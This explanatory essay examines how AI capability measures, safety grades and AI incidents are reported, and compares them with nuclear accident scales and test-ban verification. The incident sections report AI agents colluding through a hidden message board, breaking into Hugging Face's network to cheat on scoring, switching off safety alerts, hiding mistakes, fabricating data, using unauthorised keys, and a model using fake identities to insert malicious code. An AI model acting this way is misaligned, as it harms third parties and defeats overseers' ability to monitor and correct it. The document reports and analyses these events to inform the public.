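A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.33 doublings a year, which multiply the horizon by about 10. If that continued, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours by November 2027, or nearly seven working weeks. With the original doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow only 3.3 times a year. The result is also very sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. A doubling time of three months would mean growth of 16 times a year, and one of four and a half months just over six times.

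The chart cannot show whether the doubling will continue, because it records how past models did and not the computing power, money, data or research ideas that made them better. Forecasters who tried to predict future growth have had mixed success. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post that put growth at about tenfold a year, forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once one type of training used a sizeable share of computing budgets. In January, Ajeya Cotra extended the trend and guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) admitted that the forecast already looked much too low.

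Even the past trend depends on which tasks are measured. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models scored lower and newer ones higher. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had timings from people who had done them, and the rest had estimated times. Epoch AI, a research group, also found a speed-up in several other measures, but cautioned that it might not extend to work whose results are hard to check.

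METR looked for obstacles to progress during its assessment of Anthropic this autumn. Infobae reported that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle over the next 12 months, but had changed its mind several times and was not confident. This is weak evidence about next year, though better than a straight line on a chart.

### Two scores for the same model

The same model can get very different scores on a test depending on how the test is set up. ARC-AGI-3, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The newsletter thezvi quoted ARC Prize's figures for both setups in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

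One headline could truthfully say that AI had mastered the test, and another that the same model had failed almost a third of it. Astra's 100% with the adapted setup fairly shows what the model can achieve with good support, because a company building a product on it would also adapt such things as which tools it has and how it keeps track of earlier steps. The standard score is better for comparing models because every model faces the same conditions. Comparing Astra's 100% with another model's standard score means comparing results from two different tests.

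A model can also get two different scores on the same setup, depending on whether it has to answer each question correctly on a single try or on every one of several tries. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try and its mistakes are random. It will then get a question right five times in a row in only about 86% of cases (0.97^5). Real mistakes are less random, so the drop would usually be smaller. The single-try score is more useful to someone asking one question, and the repeated-try score to a company that lets a model handle thousands of similar requests.

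### Letter grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, including those from AI. In July 2026 it published grades for nine companies in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. No company did better than a C+.

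The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the categories they knew about. Each letter stands for a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each category and then averaged the six category scores.

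| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The letter grades leave out much of the information in the scores. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B− 2.7, and the institute evidently rounds down, so Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B− and OpenAI was 0.02 short of the C+ it had received the previous winter. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the same grade, although the gap between their scores was much larger than either of these margins. If three reviewers graded a category and one had given Anthropic a B instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by 0.06, enough for a B−, and the title of eWeek's *No Major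 AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) would have been false. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how close they came to this.

The four companies that did not answer the survey ranked lowest. They may well have the weakest safety practices, since Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published a full safety framework. But not answering also lowers a grade directly, because answering the survey is one of the indicators for information sharing, and indirectly, because reviewers have less information. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, which favours a company that describes its precautions well over one that takes precautions without publicising them. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh when it failed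 to return the survey for the first time, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall reflects worse safety.

Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked. An expert could therefore count a serious failing more heavily than a missing document, but two experts may grade different things under the same heading. Some indicators measure opinions as much as conduct, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The reviewers also applied the same absolute standards to every company. A smaller developer such as Mistral could fairly object that its less capable models require less elaborate plans against extreme risks, although that would not excuse weak results on ordinary safety tests.

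An overall grade also hides a company's strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, and someone choosing software and someone drafting a law will care about different grades. Neither grade certifies that a particular model is safe to use, as eWeek rightly told its readers. The report's own summary also contains a slip, since its text states that no company exceeded a C− for existential safety, but the highest grade in the table beside it is a D+.

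In a two-page version, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". School grades suit that purpose because everyone knows what an F means and no company wants one, but they are less suited to informing readers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used its headline for a finding from the text instead of a grade. That finding, that leading companies had weakened their promises to pause development, probably taught readers more than the C+ did.

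### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known attempt to put the danger to humanity into one figure. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others founded in 1945, introduced it in 1947. Midnight stands for catastrophe. According to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), its Science and Security Board sets the clock each year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

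In January 2026 the board that sets the Doomsday Clock moved it four seconds closer to midnight, the closest it has ever been. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) listed expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation among the reasons.

The clock's setting is a group's judgement, not a measurement like those in METR's chart, and unlike the scale for rating nuclear accidents, it has no published criteria for each level. Nobody can work out what a second represents, how many of the four seconds were due to AI, or whether 85 seconds is twice as dangerous as 170. The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) reports that the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, and that the board has since switched from minutes to seconds to reflect rapid changes. The smaller unit makes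 the setting look more exact, but the judgement behind it is no more precise than before.

Critics have long complained that the Doomsday Clock is inconsistent. The psychologist Steven Pinker has pointed out that it was further from midnight in 1962, during the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in 2007, a much calmer year. The *Bulletin* answers that the crisis lasted only weeks and led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a treaty limiting nuclear tests, so the longer-term danger had not grown. That is a reasonable defence of a yearly judgement about trends, but it also means the clock is no guide to how dangerous any particular week is, although many people would naturally read it that way.

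A better defense of the clock is that it is meant as a warning. The *Bulletin* chose the imagery of apocalypse and a countdown to convey a threat, and the board says leaders could turn the clock back by working together. The clock has lasted far longer than most warnings, and it gives newspapers a reason to write about nuclear treaties every January. But it is close to useless as information about AI, because readers have to go to the statement to learn why the clock moved, and after that they no longer need the clock.

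### Before repeating a figure

A figure such as "27 hours" should be reported with the kind of task, the success rate and the date, as in "In November 2026, METR estimated that the best public AI models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take skilled people around 27 hours." If the source doesn't give those details, it is safer not to repeat the number.

It also helps to look for another figure the publisher could have chosen, such as the horizon at 80% success or the score on the standard setup. If the two figures would give a friend different impressions, both belong in the sentence. For a ranking, the ranges matter more than the order. METR's January estimates were about 2 to 8 hours for GPT-5 and about 3 to 12 hours for Opus 4.5. Because these ranges overlap so much, they only weakly support a headline about a new leader.

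When a figure changes, readers should check whether the method has changed too. METR replaced tasks in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute added two indicators, one on military use and one on how companies respond to serious incidents. A company can lose marks on a new indicator for something it was already doing the year before.

The last check is to ask what would have changed the figure. A time horizon would change if the model completed more or fewer tasks, while a safety grade depends partly on what companies disclose and who sits on the panel. If the figure would have changed only if the people who set it felt differently, it is an opinion, and anyone repeating it should say whose.

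## Reporting incidents

After an incident, a developer has to explain what went wrong while its staff are still finding out, often with customers, lawyers and journalists demanding answers. It has less time to decide what to say than it does with a test result, which it can spend months deciding how to present. The first account is therefore usually short, and later accounts may differ substantially from it.

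### What readers need to know

A good incident report for lay readers covers what happened, whom it affected, how serious it was, how often such events occur, what is still unknown and what will change as a result. Seriousness includes the harm that occurred and the harm that could easily have followed. In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, for example, the software maintainer rejected the malicious code, so a report limited to actual harm would have contained almost nothing.

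Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows how much a company can usefully tell people in the first few days. It reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, such as passwords and digital keys. Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data, and promised to contact anyone affected. It had found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. The disclosure did not name the owner of the agents, because OpenAI did not connect its own tests to the break-in until 20 July, but it told customers what had happened, what the company might still find and whether they needed to do anything.

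The causes of an incident take longer to establish than the basic facts. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out which models were involved, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether a particular round of training had encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner. Readers will probably remember the first report best, so it should make clear which findings may change.

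### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI drew up rules for reporting misalignment after outsiders exposed an undisclosed incident. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki, almost unused for a decade, where OpenAI's agents had been writing. The next day, the company acknowledged that it had not told the public and promised a disclosure framework within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 16 September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and reports on six other cases.

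The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems during development, testing or use. Hürriyet Daily News reported that an incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and is not part of a wider pattern. This low threshold is sensible because a harmless incident can reveal a weakness that later causes a harmful one.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate it and put it on one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12 business days. Larger investigations, which mostly concern complex cases involving other organisations, have no fixed timetable (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected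 AI model behaviour*). OpenAI may issue an early notice in these cases, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

The deadlines are therefore strictest for the simplest cases. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious incident OpenAI has disclosed, would have gone on the track without a deadline.

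OpenAI also decides what counts as an incident, which track it goes on and whether to publish it. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal only to the company's senior leaders. OpenAI says it favours openness when a case's importance is unclear, and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Until those criteria exist, outsiders cannot tell whether a month with few published incidents means that the models behaved well or that OpenAI raised its threshold for publishing. It could help them by publishing how many cases staff flagged and how many it decided not to report, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

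The framework has already led OpenAI to publish at least one incident report before it understood the cause. In October, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it had no "satisfying explanation" for why agents had weakened an internal monitoring system. Publishing early is more useful to readers than offering a tidy explanation a year later, because they learn that the problem is still open.

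### The first six reports

All six cases came from unreleased models or training runs, as Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, noted. Financial Express listed the dates on which OpenAI discovered them, from which readers can calculate how long the public had to wait:

| What the models did | Discovered in 2026 | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Added unrelated instructions to summaries of their own work | 9 August | 38 |
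| Left themselves instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data | 9 July | 69 |
| Used an exposed access key without permission, then made up earnings figures | 25 May | 114 |
| Put a file on the internet in order to cite it as a source | 25 May | 114 |
| Exchanged messages between training exercises meant to be separate | 25 May | 114 |
| Shared files on public websites despite instructions to keep them local | 16 April | 153 |

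Even the shortest delay was more than twice the 12 business days that OpenAI now allows for a minor investigation. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had all taken months to disclose similar incidents.

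Counting from discovery also understates how long the public waited to learn of an incident. OpenAI described the six reports as covering behaviour observed in the last six months, but one of the file uploads happened in October 2025. OpenAI found it about seven months later and published it almost four months after that. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten the delay before discovery, which only better monitoring can reduce.

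Leaving the case of the exchanged messages unpublished may have done the most harm. The models had used an internal software store as a message board, and in July OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through the same store. If OpenAI had published a report within 12 business days of 25 May, it would have appeared around 10 June, a month before the break-in. The report might not have prevented anything, but OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages.

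OpenAI warned that the six cases "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models". The warning is sound, because calculating a rate requires knowing both how often something happened and how often it could have happened. In one case OpenAI found 27 altered summaries, which would be alarming out of 100 but only a curiosity out of 100 million. The UK AI Security Institute could report a rate for its incident because it had searched all 122 runs. A developer that goes from six reports to 12 next year has not necessarily become twice as dangerous, since it may have looked harder or disclosed more.

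Six cases also do not show that misalignment is rare. Hürriyet Daily News reported that when models left themselves instructions to hide mistakes, they often followed them, but it did not give a figure.

Some of the press coverage made the cases sound more alike than they were. ITPro called all six "rogue AI incidents" in its headline. In one, a model that had correctly answered a question about the size of lakes put its data on the internet because it needed a source to cite. That was unauthorised and would matter if the data were private, but few readers would picture it when they read "rogue".

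### Competing accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July, under the title "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title did not mention that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The next day's news coverage was far more alarming. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the idea of "going rogue" to OpenAI in its headline, but the article quoted the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling the event "a significant security incident".

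Both phrases are misleading, because people usually take "security incident" to mean that outsiders attacked the company, and "went rogue" suggests a machine pursuing plans of its own. A more accurate sentence would be just as short: "AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, though nobody had told them to."

For weeks, OpenAI published less about the incident than Hugging Face, its victim. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. Five days later, Hugging Face released 23 pages and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement, as Fortune noted. OpenAI had good reason to check its facts first, but Hugging Face's account became the main source on what had happened.

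OpenAI published its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, wrote that it should never have occurred, and put much of the blame on missing safeguards. In later tests, the setup used in the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this way. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It made this calculation after studying the behaviour that it wanted to catch. These findings are relevant to users, but they also reassure users about OpenAI's products.

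METR and Redwood Research, whose investigation appeared the same day, focused more on how the agents worked together. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat to pass tasks that were often impossible.

The two accounts differ most noticeably in how they treat the agents that refused. OpenAI quoted several that declined to take part or objected to particular tactics, and concluded that some ethical limits had survived. METR reported that, at the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the activity was unethical. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's examples could easily think refusal was common.

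The two reports do not independently confirm each other. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI's report drew on their findings, and the company gave them comments on emphasis and tone that led to some edits. OpenAI also let them study only a short period, so their investigation did not cover whether the company should have acted sooner.

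OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had noticed activity on the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related problem in July did not know how significant this was. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* put the failure to raise the alarm directly under its headline. In September, a Reuters investigation summarised by Financial Express reported that the agents had targeted two Hugging Face accounts as early as mid-May.

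In November, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public and that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The term "warning shot" implies a first sign of danger, whereas the state argues that OpenAI should already have seen the danger. No court has yet decided the claim, and a lawsuit is written to persuade, but OpenAI's own account of the missed signs in May makes the claim harder to dismiss.

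The lawsuit also shows that frank incident reports can create legal risk for the companies that publish them. If prosecutors can use these reports as evidence, lawyers will advise companies to publish vaguer ones. Aviation authorities in many countries deal with a similar problem by keeping safety investigations separate from assigning blame, but AI has no comparable arrangement.

Experts also disagree about the main lesson. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Fried and Sabin reported that many security specialists thought ordinary precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, blamed both weak controls and models that had improved faster than expected. Lay readers do not have to choose between these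 views, because a company can have poor security and also be surprised by how capable its models have become.

### Two accounts of the UK test

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each published a further study of the institute's July incident in October 2026. The first report had left open the innocent explanation that the model thought its target was part of the exercise. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes replaying the scenario and telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

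This makes the innocent explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since a model may not believe what a tester tells it. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so the drop in attacks may partly reflect better recognition of tests.

Anthropic described the model's conduct more harshly than the institute did. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called it "a severe form of dishonesty", while the institute had written of "unauthorised action" and "alignment failures". A company has little to gain from condemning its own product, which makes the judgement more credible. "Dishonesty" is also widely understood and describes the use of fake accounts better than "misalignment" does. But it suggests a person with a bad character, and may lead readers to expect the same conduct in their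 next chat with Claude.

The title of Anthropic's study matters as much as the adjective. It mentions the institute but not Claude, so a casual reader could think the failure was mainly the tester's. A fair one-sentence summary would name both and include the test conditions: "In a UK government test with safety filters switched off, an Anthropic model used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a real software project."

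### Legal deadlines and what the public sees

Governments have set reporting deadlines much shorter than the delays in OpenAI's first six reports, but the public will not read most of the reports they require. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report incidents to the state.

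California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out identifying details. Voters will therefore learn roughly how many serious incidents developers reported, but not which company or product was responsible.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, mainly covering events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Few, if any, of OpenAI's six cases seem to qualify.

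The European Union has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explained that the EU's code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the AI Office and national authorities instead of the public. A disused wiki full of agents' messages also does not clearly fit either category.

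Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them, organisations that were attacked and outside researchers. Publicity can also prompt disclosure faster than the law does. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its agents. It told the public the next day, when Hugging Face had already announced the attack. In the six cases that no outsider had exposed, disclosure took between 38 and 153 days.

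### How the nuclear industry rates accidents

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They needed a quick way to tell the public whether an event at a power station was a minor fault or an emergency. In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced what is now called the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES:

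| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | A minor breach of operating limits |

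Events with no safety significance are rated 0. Each step up means an event is about ten times as severe. Officials assess the effect on people and the environment, the loss of control over radioactive material inside the site, and the failure of "defence in depth", the layers of protection that should prevent an accident. The event receives the highest level it reaches on any of the three.

This allows the scale to include near misses. The fire at Vandellòs released no radiation outside the plant, but it damaged so many safety systems that it was rated 3, the highest level possible for failed protections alone.

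The scale worked much less well at Fukushima, in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami struck a nuclear power station on 11 March 2011. Japanese regulators first rated the accident 4, then raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. Most of the radioactive material released in the accident had escaped by then. The last change reflected better estimates, but people who saw the rating rise by two levels could reasonably think the accident had just become much worse.

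Countries rate their own accidents, which made the early ratings harder to trust. The head of France's nuclear regulator publicly put Fukushima at level 6 on 15 March, when Japan's official rating was still 4. The final rating of 7 caused a different misunderstanding, because it was the same as Chernobyl's although Japan estimated that Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much radiation. Level 7 has no upper limit, so the scale cannot distinguish a very large accident from one ten times larger.

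The geophysicist David Smythe argued in *Physics Today* later that year that INES was a public relations tool instead of an objective measure, and proposed a scale calculated from the amount of radiation released. His scale would have rated the two accidents differently, but it would give no weight to a near miss like Vandellòs. Families near Fukushima most needed to know whether to leave, and they could not have learned that from either scale.

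### What a scale for AI would need

Instruments can measure radiation, and it harms people in broadly predictable ways. An AI scale would have no comparable quantity to use. Raters could count people harmed, money lost, computer systems entered or days before anyone noticed, but no formula can convert a stolen password and a fabricated earnings figure into the same unit.

People would disagree even more about how to rate near misses. Hugging Face lost some private data and credentials, which is ordinary harm for a computer crime. The failure of protections was far more serious, because hundreds of agents worked together for days in a test meant to keep them apart. If an AI scale copied the INES limit on near misses, people who see the attack as a warning of catastrophe would think it was rated absurdly low. Without the limit, a harmless test failure could rank above an incident that injured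 someone.

Raters would also need rules for safeguards that testers switched off on purpose. Counting the UK institute's missing filters as a failure, for example, would penalise useful tests, and a laboratory could then earn a better safety record by testing less. The lack of live monitoring is different, because the test did not require monitoring to be off.

It can also be difficult to decide where one incident ends. OpenAI's agents used the message board in May, attacked Hugging Face in July and then gained control of part of OpenAI's network. These could be rated as one grave event or three smaller ones, just as Japan initially rated the reactors at Fukushima separately. A company rating its own incident would be tempted to split it into smaller ones. An independent body should therefore assign the ratings and mark early ones as provisional. When it changes a rating, it should say whether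 the situation has got worse or investigators have learned more.

For now, two short descriptions would probably inform people better than one number. For the Hugging Face break-in, the first could read "Harm: agents took limited private data and credentials from one company", and the second "Safeguards: agents got out of their test, and the developer took more than a week to notice." Before anyone adds a number, several groups with no stake in the result should separately rate the same 20 or 30 past incidents. If one group rates the break-in a 2 and another rates it a 5, the criteria are too vague for public use.

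## How nuclear arms control showed the public that treaties could be checked

In arms control, governments have to convince the public that an event did not happen, whereas the nuclear accident scale rates how bad an event was. A treaty is worth little if people suspect the other side of secretly breaking it. No system of checks can rule out every violation, so governments have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept and defend that decision to voters, few of whom understand the seismology used to detect underground nuclear tests.

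### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the main difficulty, because the shaking they caused could be mistaken for a small earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought they would be spies. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes his later admission that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

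The Americans at first wanted about 20 inspections a year, enough to visit one in five of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. By late 1962 they would accept eight to ten, and by early 1963 seven. Khrushchev offered two or three. He believed he was accepting an American offer, because Soviet officials thought the US negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four in a private conversation. No interpreter was present, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

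Seven inspections would catch more cheating than three. William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union. In a conversation recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), he added that American intelligence might explain as many as half of them. If 25 remain, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose among them at random, seven inspections have a 7 in 25 chance of including the test. If five of the 25 are secret tests, the chance that the inspections miss all five is (20/25) × (19/24) × … × (14/19), or about 16%, so the chance of visiting at least one is about 84%.

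| Secret tests among 25 tremors | Chance that three inspections include one | Chance that seven inspections include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 28% |
| 5 | 50% | 84% |

Real inspectors would improve these odds by picking the most suspicious tremors, but they might also visit the right place and find nothing. More importantly, the calculation doesn't show whether 84% is enough. That depends on how much harm a few undetected tests would do and how much a government wants a treaty.

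American officials looking at the same evidence disagreed about how many inspections a test ban needed. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) summarises a White House meeting that month at which the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought six or eight to ten inspections would be enough to prevent a significant test. Foster privately considered six acceptable, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five. The military chiefs opposed the ban altogether.

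The Soviet figure of two or three inspections was no more scientific. In a reply quoted beneath Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Khrushchev wrote that inspections were unnecessary and that he had offered them only to reach agreement. A War on the Rocks article that applies the episode to AI agreements describes each side's number as a political judgement about how much remaining uncertainty to accept.

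The US delegate in Geneva, Charles Stelle, came close to admitting this in public. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963), he called seven inspections a "forward move" towards the Soviet position and a "token of our genuine interest" in a ban. Romania's delegate accused the West of hiding political aims behind science. He quoted American politicians who admitted that their government had used earthquake records from the 1930s and greatly overestimated the number of tremors. Romania was a Soviet ally, but Burr and Montford also note that American data had wrongly made underground tests seem harder to identify. Stelle answered that his side had used the best data it had at the time.

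The public argument over three or seven inspections also left out what an inspection would involve. The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, complained that nobody had settled "the number of what?" Under the American plan, 20 to 28 inspectors, about 14 of them experts from the opposing nuclear side, could search up to 500 square kilometres by air and on foot, and drill if necessary. The host country could keep them out of sensitive military sites. Three visits on those terms might well reveal more than seven short, closely supervised ones, but newspapers could print a number far more easily than a list of conditions.

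In April, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), McNamara told colleagues that recent coverage of the negotiations had hardened opposition in Congress, and urged them to avoid public statements. Rusk wanted the government to stop changing its position and appearing so eager for a deal. Each concession had given critics a reason to ask why the previous, higher number had been necessary.

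On 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to a telegram from the American envoy quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Within three weeks, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

This treaty was much easier to defend. In the Congressional Record's *Mr. Fulbright. The On-Site Inspections* (1963), Senator William Fulbright responded to a colleague who had raised the lack of inspections by explaining that inspections had been needed only for underground tests. He called the treaty "self-policing" because American instruments could detect any significant violation without Soviet help. He conceded that very small tests might escape notice, but said they would not affect the balance of power. This is a good way to explain residual uncertainty to non-specialists,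 because they learn what the system could miss and why the speaker thinks the gap is tolerable. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

Underground testing continued for decades. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. In the meantime, the Reagan administration said Moscow was probably breaking the limit and demanded better verification.

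In 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended Soviet nuclear tests and declared that verification would be no obstacle to a ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, decided to test this claim. Its senior scientist Thomas Cochran proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run earthquake-monitoring stations near each country's main nuclear test site. According to *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987), NRDC presented the idea in Moscow on 22 May 1986. Six days later it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whose vice president, Evgeny Velikhov, had obtained his government's approval.

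The project's partners wanted to demonstrate that verification need not prevent a test ban, to show that scientists from the two countries could work together towards a ban, and to collect data for designing a permanent monitoring network. The first two aims were directed at politicians and the public as much as at seismologists.

NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station opened on 9 July at Karkaralinsk, in Kazakhstan, and two more opened at Bayanaul and Karasu by the end of August. All three were about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site. Pairs of American seismologists took turns working at the stations with Soviet colleagues. They began with portable instruments on the surface, while Soviet workers drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep for more sensitive ones. Rock at that depth is quieter, so the instruments can pick up weaker signals.

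NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the project's publicity campaign. By November the project had featured in dozens of national news stories, including a segment on ABC television's *20/20*. Staff had toured Chicago and New York to appear on talk shows and meet local journalists, and had spoken at universities and citizens' meetings. They felt they were bringing "a message of real hope" to people frustrated by the arms race. NRDC expected the first year to cost it $2.4 million, and called the project the largest it had ever undertaken.

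A television picture of an American scientist beside an instrument in Kazakhstan needed very little explanation, because people had heard for decades that the Soviet Union would never allow such a thing.

Both governments limited what the scientists could do. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and required the stations to shut down around each test. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments, and the scientists could switch them back on only after an official returned. Transport was so slow that the stations were off about half the time in the first weeks. Cochran argued that this did the project little harm, because its purpose was to show that instruments could detect unannounced tests. The shutdowns also gave NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never announced before.

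The Reagan administration obstructed the American half. It would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the measuring method it preferred. Moscow refused, so the seismologists' visas limited them to seven days. Working from California, they helped choose the three Nevada sites using slides, maps and rock samples. A University of Nevada team set up temporary instruments there in February 1987 without the Soviet visitors. Cochran, whose award speech is naturally one-sided, accused the administration of being afraid of scientific truth.

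Officials in Washington were divided over the project. NRDC reported that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised it publicly, while others in the government quietly encouraged and helped it. NRDC offered to hand the whole project over to the government.

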